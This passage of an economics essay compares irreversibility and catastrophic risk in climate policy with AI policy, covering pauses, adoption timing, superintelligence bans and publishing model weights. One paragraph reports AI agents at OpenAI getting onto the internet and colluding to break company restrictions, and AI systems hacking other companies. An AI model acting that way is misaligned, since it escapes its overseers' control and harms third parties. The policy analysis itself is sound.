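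That threshold appears to be one unit too high, because the draft treats the exponent of the cumulative probability as the exponent of the density. If a is 3, an η of 3 is enough for Weitzman's result, and Pindyck gives 1.5 to 4 as the usual range. So the historical record does not rule out the result as clearly as Nordhaus thought. The record may also be a poor guide to a global disaster, since a single ruined country can trade with others and receive aid.

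Low-probability outcomes can matter a lot even when every number is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributed around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 per cent or less, which the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely". Most risks that people insure against, such as car crashes, are unlikely in the same sense.

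Society must also divide its money between climate change and other possible catastrophes. Pindyck imagined twelve catastrophes, each worth 10 per cent of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Society cannot spend 120 per cent of GDP, so it would have to spend less on each. Weitzman accepted that pandemics, runaway computer systems and other threats could also be catastrophic, but judged climate change especially worrying.

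### What does the argument say about timing?

A possible catastrophe raises the expected benefit of abatement, which the standard cost-benefit rule already counts. In his 2006 essay, Pindyck warned against confusing this increase with the effect of uncertainty around a fixed expected benefit. Uncertainty alone can favour more abatement or less, even if nothing is irreversible. If a given amount of abatement is equally likely to cost nothing or four times the central estimate, its expected cost is twice that estimate and the best amount of abatement is lower. If the uncertainty is about damage and grows with emissions, the best amount is higher.

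Weitzman's argument is about the expected benefit. His 2009 model has two periods and, as Nordhaus pointed out, no policies, so it cannot show by itself whether a government should act now or in ten years. The choice depends on how much delay adds to the risk and whether a later government could still respond.

Weitzman's 2011 figures allow a rough estimate of the first. He fitted a fat-tailed distribution to climate sensitivity, with a median of 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. If ten years of delay permanently raises greenhouse gases from 450 to 475 parts per million, about the rate at which carbon dioxide was then rising, the chance of eventual warming of 10°C or more rises from 0.45 to 0.63 per cent. If such warming ended civilisation, avoiding the added risk would be worth about 15 per cent of one year's consumption with λ at 100 and 63 per cent with λ at 1,000, before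 discounting. With a normal distribution fitted to the same two numbers, the delay adds practically nothing to the risk. The risk of catastrophe can therefore be a reason to act now, but it does not make the cost of a delay unlimited.

Waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Weitzman thought that "wait and see" might be sensible for a pollutant like sulphur dioxide, which soon leaves the air, but carbon dioxide stays there much longer. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation. The oceans also take a long time to warm, so a government could commit the world to a disaster well before seeing it.

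Pindyck's "bad news principle" is that lasting pollution favours early cuts, while his "good news principle" is that sunk abatement costs favour waiting. Weitzman acknowledged both irreversibilities, and noted that slow warming makes society's mistakes last but also gives it some time to learn. He also wanted urgent research into geoengineering, such as putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. If that could cool the planet quickly and safely, a late warning would be less dangerous and waiting would be more attractive.

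Learning can also thin the tail. With 5 degrees of freedom, a Student-t variable has a 1 in 490 chance of falling more than five units below its mean. With 10, the chance is 1 in 3,700, and with a known normal distribution it is 1 in 3.5 million. More data can make many bad outcomes much less likely quite quickly, even though E[M] stays infinite without a floor.

Hwang, Reynes and Tol (2014), in *The Effect of Learning on Climate Policy under Fat-tailed Uncertainty*, modelled a decision-maker who learns about climate feedbacks by observing temperatures. Fat-tailed uncertainty raised the optimal level of abatement, but the ability to learn lowered it, as in most of the Ulphs' simulations, although learning was slow.

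### Models in which pollution can trigger a disaster

Harry Clarke and William Reed (1994), in *Consumption/Pollution Tradeoffs in an Environment Vulnerable to Pollution-Related Catastrophic Collapse*, showed that the effect of a possible disaster depends on whether pollution makes it more likely. A disaster that nobody can prevent works like a higher discount rate. In Pindyck's example, a ton emitted today does $333 of harm. A 1 per cent chance each year of a collapse that would end all further costs and benefits lowers that figure to 20/(0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01), or $286, so abatement is worth less. If emissions raise the chance of collapse, abatement also makes collapse less likely, and this added benefit may or may not outweigh the discounting effect.

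Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for Global Warming Risks*, considered a disaster that strikes when the stock of greenhouse gas crosses an unknown threshold. Any level already reached without disaster must be safe, so there is no need to go below it to avoid the threshold, but any further increase could cross it. The best policy may then be to stop the stock from growing. This reasoning holds only if the disaster promptly follows the crossing. If ice sheets respond to warming over centuries, today's concentration may already be too high even though no disaster has happened yet.

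Numerical models that include tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, generally support a higher carbon price, but estimates of the increase vary. Yongyang Cai, Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, found that five such risks raised the best price today from $15 to $116 per ton of carbon dioxide. Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found that tipping points raised the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton, by about 25 per cent in their main estimate. The estimates differ because the studies make different assumptions about the damage from tipping and how much people dislike risk.

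### Recent evidence on the tail

Very high climate sensitivity looks less likely than it did when Weitzman wrote. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, which leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman's fat-tailed distribution of 2011 puts that chance at 11 per cent. Not all scientists accept the lower figures, and James Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, estimated climate sensitivity at about 4.5°C.

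Narrowing the range for climate sensitivity does little to locate the tipping points. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, put the threshold for warm-water coral reefs at between 1 and 1.5°C of warming, with a central estimate of about 1.2°C that the world had already passed.

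## Which of these results carry over to AI policy?

A government deciding whether to restrict advanced AI also risks making a mistake that is hard to undo, whichever way it decides. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, and Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* both draw lessons from climate policy. The comparison is useful, but the irreversible steps occur at different points in AI policy than in climate policy.

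### What nobody can take back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Society can also come to depend on AI too much to give it up. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that secondary schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even if these turn out to harm learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, treat research as irreversible because people who have learned to build a bomb do not forget how. The extreme case of irreversibility is loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.

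Restricting AI mostly does not involve sunk costs like those of building a wind farm. The main drawback is that people go without AI's benefits while the restriction lasts. They never recover the benefits they have missed, and some of them may die in the meantime, but the loss stops growing when the government lifts the restriction. Other effects can last longer. A developer that pauses may not regain its lead over its rivals, and a rule may stay in force after the reason for it has gone.

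Sunk costs are therefore a weaker argument against a temporary restriction on AI than against Pindyck's $2 billion pollution policy, but a stronger one against a restriction that would be hard to repeal.

The irreversibility effect is also simpler for publishing model weights. In the Ulphs' model, learning often raises early emissions because society can make up for them by emitting less later. A developer cannot make up for publishing a dangerous model by keeping the next one private, so publishing weights is more like developing Arrow and Fisher's valley than like emitting carbon dioxide. As with greenhouse gases, irreversibility matters only if someone would later want to reverse the decision, so it matters little if equally capable weights are already public.

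### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that grows more productive every year but may prove harmful. In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If it comes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot give it up and suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. This learning depends only on time, not on how much the economy uses the technology.

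If the two technologies start out equally productive, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the yearly gain in output from using the new technology, N, instead of the old one, O. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ its yearly arrival rate, η the chance of getting stuck, D the damage per unit of output, ρ the discount rate and g the growth rate of each technology.

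Acemoglu and Lensman found that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Faster growth lengthens the wait because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay costs little compared with the enormous benefits to come. Their formula also gives these values for other assumptions:

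| Years until every sector should have adopted | Growth 0.6 points higher | Growth 1.8 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 43 | 59 |
| New technology already 20% more productive | 35 | 57 |
| Sectors have a 5% chance of getting stuck, not 50% | 15 | 24 |
| A disaster would come after 2 years on average, not 20 | 11 | 13 |

AI changes within months, so the last row may be the most relevant. It supports a delay of about a decade, not half a century. The model also leaves out risk aversion, which could change the answer a lot. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and existential risk from AI, reports that its results are "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion.

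### Learning by deploying

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reached different conclusions by assuming that society discovers harms only by using AI. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses in which society has adopted AI. He compared this with "lab learning", which Acemoglu and Lensman assume, where society can discover harms without adopting AI.

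Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 5 if it is harmful, and that a lab would detect half of all dangers. There is no discounting. The best level of adoption in the first period is then:

| How society learns | Can it reverse adoption? | 15% chance of harm | 22% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not learn | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Only by deploying | Yes | 100% | 100% |
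| Only by deploying | No | 71% | 44% |
| Only in the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Only in the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

(Two formulas in Gans's manuscript do not follow from the payoffs he sets out, so these figures come from maximising the payoffs directly.)

If the chance of harm is 15 per cent, AI is worth adopting on present knowledge. But if adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning more favours caution. A complete delay is justified if the learning happens in the lab, but only a partial one if it comes from deploying AI. At 22 per cent, AI is not worth adopting on present knowledge, but some adoption is worthwhile as an experiment if there is no other way to learn.

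Which assumption is better depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. By contrast, a developer can test before release whether a model can break into computers. Gans was mainly concerned with harms like those associated with earlier information technology, and his argument is much weaker for a disaster that would leave nobody able to respond.

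Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). They propose a cap on how far a developer may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. In their model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result even if the developer knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. They do not say how high the cap should be.

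### Counting the lives lost by waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared launching superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposed that superintelligence could end ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

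Bostrom then allowed safety research to reduce the risk over time. Without discounting, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives no wait at all if research cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves too little. The best wait is 8 months if research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, 2.6 years at 50 per cent and 1.3 years at 90 per cent.

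In Bostrom's more detailed versions, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers can then study the system itself. If they can also test how dangerous it is, the decision to deploy it should depend on the results rather than on a date fixed in advance.

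These short waits depend on counting only the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom wrote in his replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that this is the correct view. The same formula gives a much longer wait if the only aim is for humanity to survive, and other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year until superintelligence removes them. With an initial risk from superintelligence of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait is then 29 years instead of 8 months.

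### Restrict first or deploy first?

An example with made-up numbers helps compare these disagreements. Restricting a technology for one period costs B. The technology does harm H with probability p, and if society deploys it first, a share s of that harm can never be undone. If the technology is harmful, society discovers this with probability q during the restricted period, but always discovers it through deployment.

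A government that deploys first expects permanent harm of psH. One that restricts first pays B and avoids the harm only if it finds the danger in time. Restricting first is therefore better if

q × p × s × H > B

With B = 1, H = 50 and s = 0.5, the break-even value of p is 4 per cent if the restricted period always reveals the danger and 16 per cent if it does so a quarter of the time. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

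| Probability of harm above which restricting is better | q = 1 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 4% | 16% |
| Restriction lasts three periods, with no further learning | 12% | 48% |
| Half the time, a rival deploys the technology anyway | 8% | 32% |
| Only a tenth of the harm is permanent | 20% | 80% |
| Safety work halves the harm from any danger that tests miss | 4% | 6.4% |

A larger H lowers all of these figures, which is how Weitzman's argument about catastrophe applies here. But if people learn nothing and make nothing safer during the restricted period, it only postpones the harm, however large H is. The case for a pause therefore depends on what researchers and regulators would do during it.

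Governments can also choose something between full deployment and restriction. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case to companies, which can use a pilot to learn about AI while keeping the option to wait. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale brings a tenth of the benefit, does a tenth of the permanent harm and reveals the danger 80 per cent of the time. If p is 10 per cent and q is 0.25, the expected loss is 2.5 for full deployment, 2.9 for restriction and 1.6 for the trial. A trial does not help if a single copy can do all the damage, as with published weights or an AI system that escapes control.

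### Where the comparison with climate is weakest

Opponents of a pause can cite what followed a 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the call looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

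Supporters can point to an incident that came to light a month later. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI systems hacked into other companies' systems. People can therefore learn about serious dangers without a public release, but restricting only releases would leave some of those dangers in place.

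The speed of AI progress also supports both sides. Researchers may learn in months what climate scientists learn in decades, so a short pause could be enough. But rules can go out of date just as fast. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that a government may lock in bad rules if it acts too early and may be unable to govern the technology if it acts too late. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate AI now, whether or not those governments expect AI to go well. Building that capacity would raise q in the example above. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

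Acting alone probably achieves less for a country on AI than on the climate. A country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions usually prevents some warming even if others do nothing, but one that stops building a dangerous AI system may prevent nothing if a rival, perhaps a less careful one, builds it a few months later. Supporters of restrictions reply that this is a reason to seek an international agreement. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying they would support a pause or slowdown if others did the same. Bostrom objects that some countries might cheat and that strict enforcement could make a pause permanent.

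The strongest moral argument against delay is that 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. In the example, these deaths are part of B. Advocates of a pause can answer that only the deaths that faster progress would have prevented should count, and that doctors and scientists could keep using existing AI in the meantime. A pause would still lead to more deaths if more powerful systems would have brought cures sooner.

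### A ban on superintelligence and the release of open weights

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules for reviewing models. It defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

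The models support the pause more than the permanent ban. Learning is valuable only if it can change a later decision, and the ban would stay in place even if researchers found a way to make superintelligence safe. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill for a related reason. He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far.

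Supporters of a ban can reply that Congress can repeal a law, whereas it may be impossible to undo superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), expects an "existential catastrophe" on the current path and called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Someone who thinks disaster that likely would expect much more harm from superintelligence than from a ban that lasts too long. But repeal requires a political majority as well as good evidence.

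The pause also has a weakness. It would end when the agency has its rules ready, which could be before anyone knows whether the systems are safe, or long after. Tying its end to the results of safety tests would be closer to the recommendations of Bostrom and of Koh and Sanguanmoo, although Bostrom doubts that a government could specify the criteria precisely enough.

A developer can get much of the benefit of learning before taking the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. It can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and publish the weights later if no serious danger appears. The delay disadvantages researchers and companies that need to run or modify the model themselves. Offering the model this way also leaves some dangers undiscovered, because people can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. The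 developer would therefore need to test versions without safeguards before publishing.
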